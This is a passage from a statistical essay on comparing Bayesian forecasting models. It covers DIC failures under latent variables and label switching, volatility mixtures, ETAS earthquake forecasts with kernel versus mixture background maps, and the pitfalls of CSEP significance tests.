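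Modellers still use the conditional version because it is much easier to compute. Chan and Grant derive formulas that make the observed-data DIC fast to compute for three families of models. In a factor model, for example, a few hidden factors drive many observed series. If the factors and the noise are both normal, the observed series are also normal, and modellers can compute their covariances from the parameters without simulating the factors.

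Chan and Grant then applied the different versions to stock portfolio returns, American macroeconomic series, and data on women's body mass index and wages. The conditional DICs generally had much larger numerical errors, meaning that they varied more between repeated runs of the same calculation. This error grows with the number of hidden values. In the example with 100 hidden values, at r = 0.9 and with 1,000 independent posterior draws, the conditional DIC has a numerical standard error of about 0.8, compared with about 0.09 for a model with a single ordinary parameter and no hidden values. Stock returns over several decades involve thousands of hidden volatilities, so the numerical error can be larger than the difference in DIC between two models.

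Stochastic volatility models have no such formulas, although DIC has often been used to compare them. The hidden volatility affects the variance of the return, not its mean, and Jensen and Maheu (2010), in *Bayesian semiparametric stochastic volatility modeling*, note that the likelihood then has no analytical solution. The modeller has to average over the volatilities numerically. One-day-ahead predictive likelihoods also require this averaging, but the modeller needs them for forecasting anyway.

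### Components that swap labels

Mixtures cause a further problem, even for the observed-data DIC. Suppose a data set contains equal numbers of observations from two normal distributions, centred on −2 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The modeller knows everything except the two centres. Swapping the labels of the two distributions doesn't change the density, so the posterior has two equally high peaks, and the draws may switch between them.

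If half the draws are at each peak, the posterior mean of both centres is about zero. DIC's plug-in deviance is then calculated from a single normal distribution around zero, where there are hardly any data. This forecast scores 1.37 nats per observation lower than the correct mixture, so with 20 observations the plug-in deviance is about 55 too high and p_D is around −50 instead of 2. Because DIC equals the average deviance plus p_D, the error lowers DIC by more than 50 and makes the mixture look far better than it is.

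Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh found the same effect in factor models. In their model, one hidden factor influences six measured variables through six coefficients called loadings. Reversing the signs of all the loadings leaves the likelihood unchanged. They simulated 1,200 data sets of 400 or 800 cases and sampled each posterior with four chains, which are independent runs of the sampling software. The model has 18 parameters, so the penalty should be close to 18.

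| Estimate of the effective number of parameters | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_D | −1,307.1 | −9,450.1 | 18.2 |
| Variance version | 19.0 | 16.6 | 21.4 |
| WAIC | 17.4 | 16.2 | 18.4 |
| Leave-one-out | 17.4 | 16.2 | 18.5 |

p_D was negative for 1,065 of the data sets, exactly those in which the chains had settled on different signs. That count is close to the 1,050 expected if each of the four chains settles on a sign at random, since all four then agree one time in eight. The errors roughly doubled when the sample size doubled, because a badly placed plug-in value adds error for each observation scored.

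If the modeller uses the variance version of the penalty but still measures fit with the plug-in deviance, the criterion is too high by about as much as the standard DIC is too low, so a good model can look very poor. Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh therefore drop the plug-in deviance and add the variance penalty to the average deviance. In their factor models, the result typically differed from WAIC by one to two points.

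WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation correct this fault because they average the density that each draw gives to an observation, and that density is the same however the components are labelled. Jensen and Maheu say that, for the same reason, label switching doesn't affect the forecasts from their Dirichlet process mixture, although it does prevent them from matching a particular cluster to, say, recessions.

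Ordering the labels, for example by requiring the first centre to be the lower one, doesn't solve the problem when the mixture has too many components. In a three-component model of data from two components, the third component can be empty or a copy of either of the others. All these settings give the same density, and draws can move between them, so the posterior mean again falls somewhere in the middle and matches none of them. DIC is therefore most likely to fail for overfitted mixtures, where its penalty matters most.

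*Model Selection for Mixture Models* (Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert, 2018) reviews attempts to define a better DIC for mixtures. In 2006, Gilles Celeux and others compared eight versions and found the criterion very unstable on a well-known set of galaxy measurements. In a later study of Alzheimer's disease data, the marginal likelihood strongly favoured two components under every prior the researchers tried. One version of DIC always selected a single component. Another, which replaces the posterior mean with the posterior's highest point, selected two to four components depending on the prior. Using the highest point avoids the problem with swapped labels but doesn't make the ranking reliable.

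In a Dirichlet process mixture, the number of clusters changes from draw to draw, so the cluster parameters have no ordinary posterior mean. One substitute is to plug in the posterior-averaged density at each observation. The resulting penalty can't be negative, because the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms. Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh object that this penalty stops growing when extra components no longer change the density, so it doesn't reflect the model's increasing complexity. The objection matters when estimating the number of components, but it is less serious for forecasting, because components that don't change the density don't change the forecasts either.

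WAIC and leave-one-out both need a likelihood that splits into separate contributions, and Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh point out that some models lose this property once the hidden variables have been averaged out. Examples are spatial models and models of exams in which every student answers every question. Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh's version of DIC still works for these models because it needs only the deviance of the whole data set at each draw. But like the other criteria, it can't include a kernel estimate that stays fixed across the draws in its complexity penalty.

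### When the flexible model forecasts better

These faults mean that DIC may be unable to tell a good flexible component from an overfitted one, but they don't show that flexible components forecast badly. Jensen and Maheu's work on volatility is a useful test because it compares flexible and simpler models by their forecasts of later returns.

Their 2012 model includes a shock to each day's return and a shock to the next day's volatility. The simpler version assumes that the two shocks are jointly normal, while the flexible version models their joint distribution with a Dirichlet process mixture. When they fitted the mixture to 1,000 returns simulated from the simpler model, it used one cluster on average, and its forecast was nearly identical to the simpler model's.

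On 7,319 daily returns of the American stock market from 1980 to 2008, the mixture used an average of 4.4 clusters. One covered ordinary days, and another covered only a dozen or so days with sizable market falls. The Bayes factor was about 20 to 1 in favour of the flexible model over the simpler one, and slightly more than 10 to 1 even with a prior that strongly favoured the simpler model.

They also compared one-day-ahead forecasts for the 540 trading days from 8 November 2006 to the end of 2008, fitting the models only to returns since January 2006. The flexible model finished 4.1 nats ahead, or odds of about 60 to 1. Its lead jumped on 27 February 2007, when the market fell 3.4 per cent, and briefly passed 5 nats in the summer of 2008 before shrinking during the financial crisis.

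Jensen and Maheu call the final lead of 4.1 nats strong evidence, following a conventional scale for Bayes factors. It is less decisive as a forecast comparison. The lead averages 0.008 nats per day. If one model is right and the other is close to it, a total lead of this size has a standard deviation of about 2.9 nats, so 4.1 nats is only about 1.4 standard deviations from zero. The result favours the flexible model, but 540 days aren't enough to be sure.

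Jensen and Maheu's 2010 paper suggests how much data such a model needs. They compared two Dirichlet process mixtures for the distribution of daily returns. In the fuller version, the clusters can differ in both centre and spread, so the distribution can be lopsided. In the restricted version, only the spread varies. When they fitted the models to 6,815 returns, the fuller version gave large falls a higher probability than large rises, a difference the symmetric models couldn't represent.

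For forecasting, Jensen and Maheu used a much shorter record of 755 returns from 2006 to 2008 and combined the two mixtures with two simpler volatility models in an optimal pool. The restricted mixture got a weight of 0.73, a model with Student t shocks got 0.27, and the fuller mixture got none. Jensen and Maheu think the fuller mixture got no weight because 755 returns are too few to learn about the asymmetry. Without the restricted mixture, the pool's log score over some 650 daily forecasts fell by 2.76 nats, from −886.38 to −889.14. This difference is small because the pool's weights were chosen to maximise the score on those same days, so the short record gives only modest support even to the restricted mixture.

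## Earthquake forecasts where the methods disagree

Jensen and Maheu had thousands of daily returns from which to learn the shape of a flexible component. A seismologist who studies one region may have only a few hundred earthquakes from which to learn a flexible map of where new sequences start. DIC and held-out scores have ranked two ways of estimating that map in opposite orders.

### The ETAS model

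The ETAS model forecasts a rate, the number of earthquakes expected per unit of time and area, and updates it after every earthquake. At time t and place (x, y) the rate is

λ(t, x, y) = μ(x, y) + Σᵢ κ(mᵢ) × r(t − tᵢ) × s(x − xᵢ, y − yᵢ),

where the sum runs over all earlier earthquakes. The background rate μ varies from place to place but not over time. An earthquake of magnitude m directly triggers κ(m) aftershocks on average, a number that grows exponentially with m. The functions r and s spread those aftershocks over the following days and the surrounding area. Both fall off as powers, so a few aftershocks come years later or far away.

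Kolev and Ross run their simulations with parameter values from an earlier study of north-eastern Japan. With these values, an earthquake at the smallest magnitude in the catalogue triggers 0.32 aftershocks on average, and one three units larger triggers 22. Because small earthquakes are much more common, the average over all magnitudes is 0.83. Aftershocks trigger further aftershocks, so each background earthquake starts a family of 5.8 on average, counting itself, and about five in six earthquakes are aftershocks.

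The log score of an ETAS forecast is the sum of the logarithms of the forecast rate at the time and place of each earthquake that occurred, minus the total number of earthquakes forecast. Raising the rate everywhere increases the sum but also increases the number subtracted.

### Two background maps

Kolev and Ross build their kernel map from every earthquake in the fitting data before they estimate anything else, and then hold it fixed. They point out that this biases the map. It should show only where background earthquakes occur, but it also includes aftershocks, so it assigns too much of the background rate to places that had many aftershocks following a large earthquake.

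The mixture version learns its map from background earthquakes alone. Since it is not known which earthquakes those are, the sampling software randomly assigns each earthquake either to the background or to an earlier earthquake, with probabilities proportional to their shares of the rate at that time and place. For example, if the total rate is 0.5 and the background contributes 0.2, the earthquake is assigned to the background with a probability of 40 per cent. Given these assignments, the software draws a new mixture from its posterior, updates the other parameters and repeats the cycle. The forecasts therefore also include the uncertainty about which earthquakes were aftershocks.

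### Results in four regions

Kolev and Ross fitted both versions to the earlier part of each of four catalogues and scored them on the rest. The figures here are from their 2020 paper. Ross and Kolev (2022), *Semiparametric Bayesian forecasting of SpatioTemporal earthquake occurrences*, gives a revised account of the model.

| Region | Earthquakes held out | DIC, kernel | DIC, mixture | Held-out score, kernel | Held-out score, mixture |
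|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vrancea, Romania | 46 | 2,710.2 | 2,731.2 | −43.88 | −37.86 |
| Zakynthos and Kefalonia, Greece | 109 | 846.5 | 903.6 | −36.66 | −31.00 |
| Friuli, Italy | 20 | 946.7 | 995.6 | −36.36 | −29.11 |
| Italy | 2,171 | −6,318.8 | −7,403.2 | 11,580.85 | 11,552.51 |

In the three small regions, DIC favours the kernel by 21 to 57 points, but the mixture scores higher on the held-out earthquakes, by 6.02 nats in Vrancea, 5.66 in Zakynthos and Kefalonia, and 7.25 in Friuli. For Italy as a whole, DIC favours the mixture by 1,084 points, but the kernel scores higher on the held-out earthquakes by 28.34 nats.

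The lead in Friuli means that the mixture gave the 20 later earthquakes about 1,400 times the probability density that the kernel did. This is strong evidence against the kernel version being exactly right. If it were, a rival would have a probability of at most e^(−L) of finishing L nats ahead, by the same reasoning as in the anytime-valid tests. For the smallest of the three leads, this bound is 1 in 287. Dependence between aftershocks doesn't weaken the argument, because each forecast already takes the earlier earthquakes into account. But the same bound rules out the mixture version for Italy, and few seismologists would expect either version to be exactly right.

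When both versions are wrong, how reliable a lead is depends on how much the lead varies from one earthquake to the next. Kolev and Ross give no standard errors. If one version were right and the other close to it, a total lead of L nats would have a standard deviation of about √(2L). The three leads would then be 1.7, 1.7 and 1.9 standard deviations from zero, and Italy's would be 3.8. These figures are probably too high, because a model that forecasts an aftershock sequence badly scores worse on many earthquakes at once.

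The Greek catalogue has 343 earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more in the 49 years to the end of 2017, or seven a year, and 109 in 2018, the test year. An earthquake of magnitude 6.8 struck off Zakynthos in October 2018, and most of the 109 were probably its aftershocks. The background map forecasts where new sequences begin, and a normal year has only about seven earthquakes, including aftershocks, so the test of the map probably depends on fewer than ten earthquakes. Some of the mixture's lead could even come from the aftershock parameters, which are fitted separately for each map.

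A single earthquake can also produce a lead of this size. Suppose the kernel map for Friuli used a bandwidth of 5 km, and one later earthquake occurred 20 km from the nearest of the 310 past ones, with the others further away. The map's density there would be about 24,000 times lower than that of an even spread over the region, a loss of 10 nats. The aftershock terms have long tails and would offset part of that loss. Without a score for each earthquake, we can't tell whether the 7.25 nats came from 20 small gains or one large one.

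### Whether the kernel map overfitted

Kolev and Ross conclude that the kernel overfits in the three small regions, because it does better on the fitting data but worse on later earthquakes. Their DIC is consistent with this, since its penalty doesn't include a map that stays fixed across the posterior draws.

A small amount of overfitting would be enough to explain the kernel's DIC advantage. In Vrancea, that advantage is 10.5 nats over 529 fitted earthquakes, or 0.02 nats each. If the kernel bump centred on each earthquake supplied 2 per cent of the modelled rate there, removing those bumps would cancel the advantage. With earthquakes spread evenly over the region and no aftershocks, a bandwidth of about 10 km would give that share. Aftershocks would lower the share, so the bandwidth would have to be narrower. In the Greek region and Friuli, the required share is about 8 per cent. The paper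 doesn't report the bandwidths, so overfitting on this scale is plausible but unproven.

The bias that Kolev and Ross describe would produce the same pattern without any overfitting. Friuli had 10.7 recorded earthquakes a year in the fitting period and 1.3 a year in the test period. The fitting period includes the magnitude 6.5 earthquake of May 1976 and its many aftershocks. A kernel map built from them puts much of the background rate in that area, however smooth the bumps are. If the 20 later earthquakes occurred elsewhere in the region, the kernel would score badly because its map counts aftershocks as background, not because it is too detailed.

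Two changes to the kernel version would distinguish between these explanations. If the map was too detailed, widening the bandwidth should improve the forecasts. If aftershocks had distorted the map, building it only from estimated background earthquakes should improve them. Kolev and Ross discuss the second change, known as declustering, but warn that it leaves few earthquakes for choosing a bandwidth.

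Both explanations fit Italy less well. DIC and the held-out score estimate roughly the same quantity, so the DIC difference between two models implies how far one should lead on the test earthquakes. That lead, in nats, is half the DIC difference multiplied by the ratio of test earthquakes to fitted ones, which adjusts for sample size.

| Region | Earthquakes fitted | Lead implied by DIC, in nats | Actual lead, in nats |
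|---|---|---|---|
| Vrancea | 529 | Kernel by 0.9 | Mixture by 6.0 |
| Zakynthos and Kefalonia | 343 | Kernel by 9.1 | Mixture by 5.7 |
| Friuli | 310 | Kernel by 1.6 | Mixture by 7.3 |
| Italy | 4,669 | Mixture by 252 | Kernel by 28 |

In Vrancea and Friuli, the implied leads are so small that DIC hardly contradicts the test scores. In Italy, the two differ by 280 nats, and the missing penalty can't explain this because it favours the kernel. Kolev and Ross's reasoning about the small regions would imply that the mixture overfitted Italy. They suggest instead that the kernel did well because most Italian earthquakes in the catalogue occurred in a fairly small area.

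The kernel gives too much weight to old aftershock zones, which may have helped it on this test set. The fitting period includes the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, and the test period includes the 2016 central Italian sequence, which began some 50 km away. The kernel's lead may therefore depend partly on where one sequence happened to occur, even though the test set contains 2,171 earthquakes.

The DIC values may also be unreliable. Kolev and Ross use the variance version of the penalty, partly because the posterior mean of the mixture map is hard to compute. But their formula for DIC also measures fit at the posterior mean, and they don't explain what they used in its place. In one of their simulated catalogues, DIC favours the kernel by 1,890 points, or 945 nats, while the kernel's average lead on held-out data is 1.2 nats. An error of that size in the mixture's DIC could easily decide any of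 the comparisons in the small regions.

### Simulated catalogues

Simulations remove some of these doubts, because the researcher knows the true background. Kolev and Ross simulated 189 catalogues from the ETAS model, using 63 settings of the aftershock parameters with each of three background maps. The maps were one round hill, two hills, and a straight fault with some scatter around it. Each catalogue had about 98 background earthquakes for fitting and 16 for testing, plus aftershocks. These are the numbers of catalogues in which each measure favoured the kernel.

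| True background | Catalogues | Highest likelihood on fitting data | DIC | Mean held-out log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hill | 63 | 49 | 54 | 52 |
| Two hills | 63 | 26 | 33 | 27 |
| Straight fault | 63 | 32 | 35 | 27 |
| Total | 189 | 107 | 122 | 106 |

The kernel was better for the single-hill map, and the mixture was slightly better for the other two. DIC favoured the kernel in 16 more catalogues than the held-out likelihood did.

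The unpenalised likelihood on the fitting data favoured the kernel 107 times, almost exactly as often as the held-out likelihood did. If the kernel fitted well because of overfitting, it should have won more often on the fitting data than on the test data. There is a sign of this for the fault (32 wins against 27), but not overall. Adding the penalty raised the kernel's total from 107 to 122. A penalty that counts the flexibility of the mixture's map but not the kernel's would have this effect. In these simulations, the bias in DIC therefore seems to come more from the unequal penalty than from an inflated fit.

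All the measures, including the highest held-out likelihood, favoured the same version in 159 of the 189 simulated catalogues, so DIC and the mean held-out likelihood disagreed in at most 30 (16 per cent). They disagreed in all four real catalogues, which would happen about once in 1,600 tries at a rate of 16 per cent. Unlike real earthquakes, the simulated ones came from the ETAS model itself, with fixed parameters. This suggests that the real disagreements arose partly because the model is wrong or because earthquake behaviour changed between the fitting and test periods.

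Kolev and Ross also looked for a rule for choosing between the versions. They expected the mixture to do better when aftershocks are numerous and widely scattered, because the kernel map then looks least like the true background. The mixture tended to do better in catalogues that covered a larger area, which a seismologist can check before fitting a model. The share of background earthquakes was a much weaker guide. Its correlation with the mixture's advantage was about −0.27, so it accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation.

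### Weekly forecasts for the Tian Shan

*Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (Alim, 2026) reports scores for each week, which show how a few cases can decide a comparison that seems to have thousands. The study forecasts the weekly number of earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more in 17 cells, each three degrees wide, across the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains of Central Asia. The test set covers 144 weeks, or 2,448 cell-weeks, but only six cell-weeks had three or more earthquakes.

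Alim fitted a separate ETAS model to each cell. With Poisson counts, whose variance equals their mean, the expected number of cell-weeks with three or more earthquakes was 0.72, but six occurred. Under these models, the probability of six or more is about 1 in 11,000. The Poisson forecasts leave out the aftershocks of earthquakes that occur during the forecast week. Alim then kept the expected counts but switched to a negative binomial distribution, which has one extra parameter, the dispersion, that allows the variance to exceed the mean. This raised the expected number of such cell-weeks to 4.45, which is consistent with the six observed.

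The comparison of this ETAS model with a neural network was less clear. The ETAS model with dispersion scored better by 0.0032 nats per cell-week, or 7.8 nats in total. Alim calculated that a 144-week test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 0.0045, using the same factor of 2.8 standard errors as the test-planning formula. The Diebold–Mariano test gave a p-value of 0.043.

These results are compatible. The observed gap is about 2.0 standard errors, just enough for significance but less than the 2.8 that a well-powered test requires. Alim concludes that the data can't show which model is better. A 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from about zero to 0.0063, so the ETAS model is probably better, though perhaps by a negligible amount. If the true gap is 0.0032, a test with 80 per cent power would need about 285 weeks.

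The outcome of training a network also depends on random numbers. The gap of 0.0032 is an average over five training runs, and in one of them it was only 0.0004. The gap is also an average over weeks. The network scored worse in quiet weeks and better in active ones, so a weighted average of the two forecasts might beat both, although Alim didn't test one.

The result of a comparison between the network and a simpler linear model depended on a single cell-week. Alim gave the linear model a separate constant for each cell and tested both models over five years. The network's Poisson deviance, measured relative to a perfect forecast of each count, was 3.41 per cent lower. But one cell had no earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more from 2010 to 2019, so the linear model's constant for that cell fell towards minus infinity and its forecasts reached the permitted minimum of 10⁻⁹. The cell then had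 two earthquakes in one week of April 2020.

That cell-week added 81.7 to the linear model's deviance, or 40.8 nats. Over the other 4,419 cell-weeks, the network was 0.73 per cent worse (p = 0.76). A prior that pulled each cell's constant towards the others would have prevented the problem. A kernel map with a narrow bandwidth has the same weakness, since it gives almost zero probability to earthquakes in places without past ones.

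Alim then froze the code and models, downloaded the data from January 2024 to September 2026, and scored forecasts from models fitted only to data through 2023. A magnitude 7.0 earthquake on 22 January 2024 dominated this blind test. Forty-five earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more followed it in one cell-week, whereas the most in any cell-week of the fitting data was 22. The first four months contained 87 of the 200 test earthquakes.

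| Model | Forecast total as a multiple of the actual total | Mean deviance, whole period | Mean deviance from May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETAS | 0.64 | 0.592 | 0.305 |
| Neural network | 0.74 | 0.570 | 0.311 |
| Linear, with cell constants | 4.10 | 1.103 | 0.315 to 0.323 |
| Linear, without cell constants | 166.9 | 28.2 | 0.315 to 0.323 |

Lower deviance is better. The models have similar deviance from May 2024 onwards, but very different deviance over the whole period because they responded differently to inputs outside the range of the fitting data. The linear models forecast the logarithm of the expected count, so their forecasts can grow exponentially as an input increases. One of them forecast 9,957 earthquakes in a single cell-week, while the network never forecast more than 2.1.

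The ETAS model was wrong in the other direction. For the cell with the large earthquake, Alim had fitted it to only 30 earthquakes, the largest of magnitude 6.1, and its estimated aftershock rate fell as quickly as the settings allowed. Its expected count for the week after the 45 earthquakes was 0.076, but eight more occurred. Assuming Poisson counts, its log score for that cell and week is −31.3. A conventional ranking on the 144 earlier weeks could not have predicted any of this, because those weeks contained no comparable burst of earthquakes.

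### Prospective tests

The most rigorous tests use earthquakes that happen after the modellers have submitted their forecasts. Molkenthin, Zöller and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Earthquake Forecasting Using Gaussian Process Modeling*, note that many models can reproduce known features of seismicity, but their ability to forecast future earthquakes isn't always known in advance. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international project, runs these prospective tests. Participants agree beforehand on the region, the period, the magnitudes that count, the catalogue and the scoring method. A typical forecast gives the expected number of earthquakes in each cell of a 0.1-degree grid.

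CSEP compares two models by their information gain per earthquake. If N earthquakes occur, the gain of model A over model B is

(1/N) × Σᵢ log(λ_A,i / λ_B,i) − (N_A − N_B)/N,

where λ_A,i is A's expected number in the cell of earthquake i and N_A is A's expected total. This is the difference in Poisson log scores divided by the number of earthquakes. Suppose B expects nine earthquakes, A expects 12 and ten occur. If A's rate is 1.5 times B's in every cell that had an earthquake, A gains 0.405 from the first term and loses 0.3 from the second, for a net gain of 0.105 nats per earthquake. If A merely raised all of B's rates by a third, it would gain 0.288 and lose 0.3, finishing slightly behind.

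*Efficient testing of earthquake forecasting models* (Rhoades, Schorlemmer and colleagues, 2010) proposed a paired t-test to decide whether a gain is significant. The test treats the gains on the N earthquakes as a sample and divides their average by its standard error. It is quick to compute and compares two models directly, whereas an earlier CSEP test mainly checked whether the data were consistent with one of them. Rhoades and colleagues describe the t-test as approximate and say it becomes more reliable as the number of earthquakes grows.

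The number of target earthquakes in a forecasting experiment is often small. The Italian experiment had recorded only nine since August 2009 when Taroni, Zechar and Marzocchi (2014) reviewed it in *Assessing annual global M6+ seismicity forecasts*. They warn that one earthquake sequence can dominate a regional experiment. One remedy is to test forecasts for the whole world, which gave them between 91 and 108 earthquakes a year.

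In the global experiment, a model called TripleS, which smooths past earthquakes with a kernel, forecast an expected number of exactly zero earthquakes in many cells. Earthquakes occurred in such cells in three of the four years, so its score in those years was minus infinity. Taroni and colleagues replaced the zeros with 10⁻³⁰⁰ to examine the rest of its performance, but each such earthquake still lowers the model's score by about 690 nats.

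They also recommend a sign test when the gains are skewed, because it tests the median gain, which a few extreme values barely affect. This makes the test more stable, but it no longer tests the average gain. A worse forecast can score higher on about half of all outcomes, as in the example of forecasts A and B, and in earthquake forecasting the rare large differences are often the ones that matter.

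Later tests confirm that one sequence can change a ranking. In *Are Regionally Calibrated Seismicity Models More Informative than Global Models?*, Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2023) compared 19 regional models with one global model on earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more from 2014 to 2021. The test sets had 38 earthquakes in California, 47 in New Zealand and 11 in Italy. The rankings in Italy partly contradicted those from 2009 to 2014. One version of TripleS ranked among the top three time-independent models in the earlier period, but the whole TripleS family did worse than the global model in the later one. Bayona and colleagues attribute such changes mainly to the 2012 Emilia sequence, which included 11 of the earthquakes in the earlier test.

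Their results also show that kernel maps can forecast well. In California, the best model smoothed the locations of earthquakes of magnitude 2 and above, with a bandwidth that varied from place to place, and gained about 1.0 nat per earthquake over the global model. A similar model was one of the two best in Italy. Bayona and colleagues find that performance depends strongly on the amount of smoothing. The weak results in the three small regions may therefore come from Kolev and Ross's choice to use a fixed bandwidth or to include aftershocks, rather than from kernel estimation itself.

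### The power of the spatial test

CSEP also tests each model separately. Its spatial test simulates many sets of earthquakes from the forecast map and checks whether the real earthquakes score unusually badly compared with the simulated ones. *Statistical power of spatial earthquake forecast tests* (Asim, Hainzl and colleagues, 2023) examines how many earthquakes this test needs to reject an obviously wrong map that spreads the rate evenly over the world. On the usual fine grid, the test needs more than 32,000, or about 300 years of earthquakes of magnitude 5.95 or more.

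The test fails because there are so many cells that almost every earthquake falls in its own. An even map then gives nearly the same score to any set of earthquakes, whether they follow the edges of tectonic plates or are scattered at random, so the real earthquakes score about the same as the simulated ones.

Asim and colleagues recommend a grid whose cells are small where past earthquakes were common and large elsewhere. On this grid, the test reaches its maximum power with as few as eight earthquakes. For example, if one cell covers half of a region and all eight new earthquakes fall inside it, a forecast that spreads earthquakes evenly over the region would have given that result a probability of 1 in 256.

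This doesn't mean that eight earthquakes are enough to rank two good models. An even map is very easy to beat, and merging cells hides differences between maps within each merged cell, which might be where the kernel and mixture maps mostly differ.

### Why the paired t-test finds too many differences

The paired t-test estimates uncertainty only from the cells and periods that had earthquakes, and it ignores variation in the expected totals and the dependence between earthquakes. Brehmer and colleagues identified this fault, which is more serious than low power, in their study of seven-day forecasts for Italy.

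Suppose, as an extreme example, that forecast L expects ten earthquakes in a region and forecast H doubles every rate, so it expects 20. H gains 0.693 nats on each earthquake and loses ten nats for its higher total, so it finishes ahead if at least 15 earthquakes occur and behind otherwise. Because all the gains are identical, the t-test's standard error is zero and any lead is infinitely significant. Going from 14 earthquakes to 15 therefore changes the result from certainty that L is better to certainty that H is. The test leaves out the real uncertainty, which is about how many earthquakes will occur.

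Brehmer and colleagues checked the size of the error by simulation. They created two equally good forecasts by randomly assigning the forecasts of two Italian models between them each day. A test at the 10 per cent level should find a difference in about 10 per cent of repetitions, but the paired t-test found one in 46.5 per cent. Using only the forecasts issued on Mondays, so that the seven-day periods didn't overlap, did not help. The Diebold–Mariano test on daily scores worked correctly.

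The rankings depend heavily on the choice of test. The comparisons below set the best single model, an ETAS model by Lombardi and Marzocchi, against the other two models and the two weighted averages.

| Comparison | Gain per earthquake, in nats | Paired t-test statistic | Diebold–Mariano statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression-weighted average over Lombardi–Marzocchi | 0.053 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| Lombardi–Marzocchi over score-weighted average | 0.061 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
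| Lombardi–Marzocchi over a second ETAS model | 0.253 | 11.4 | 1.6 |
| Lombardi–Marzocchi over a short-term probability model | 0.925 | 24.0 | 2.5 |

Every difference is highly significant under the paired t-test, but only the last is clearly significant under the Diebold–Mariano test, even though the data cover 15 years and about 262 different earthquakes. Brehmer and colleagues recommend keeping the information gain as a measure but replacing the t-test. They also prove that the information gain is a valid way to compare forecasts of expected earthquake numbers whatever the distribution of the actual numbers, Poisson or not.

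The comparison of the kernel and mixture maps has no measure of uncertainty, but the ETAS results allow a rough estimate. The gain of 0.253 nats per earthquake over the second ETAS model has a Diebold–Mariano statistic of 1.56, which implies a standard error of 0.16 with 262 earthquakes. With 20 earthquakes and the same variability per earthquake, the standard error would be 0.59. The mixture's lead of 0.36 nats per earthquake in Friuli would then be 0.6 standard errors. Its lead would be 0.3 standard errors in Vrancea and 0.2 in Zakynthos and Kefalonia.

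These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because two independently built models should differ more than two versions of one model that share everything except the background map. The earlier estimate of 1.9 standard deviations for Friuli is probably too optimistic, because it assumed that one version was right and the other close to it. The true value is likely to lie between the two, so the mixture's lead in Friuli is probably not significant at the 5 per cent level.
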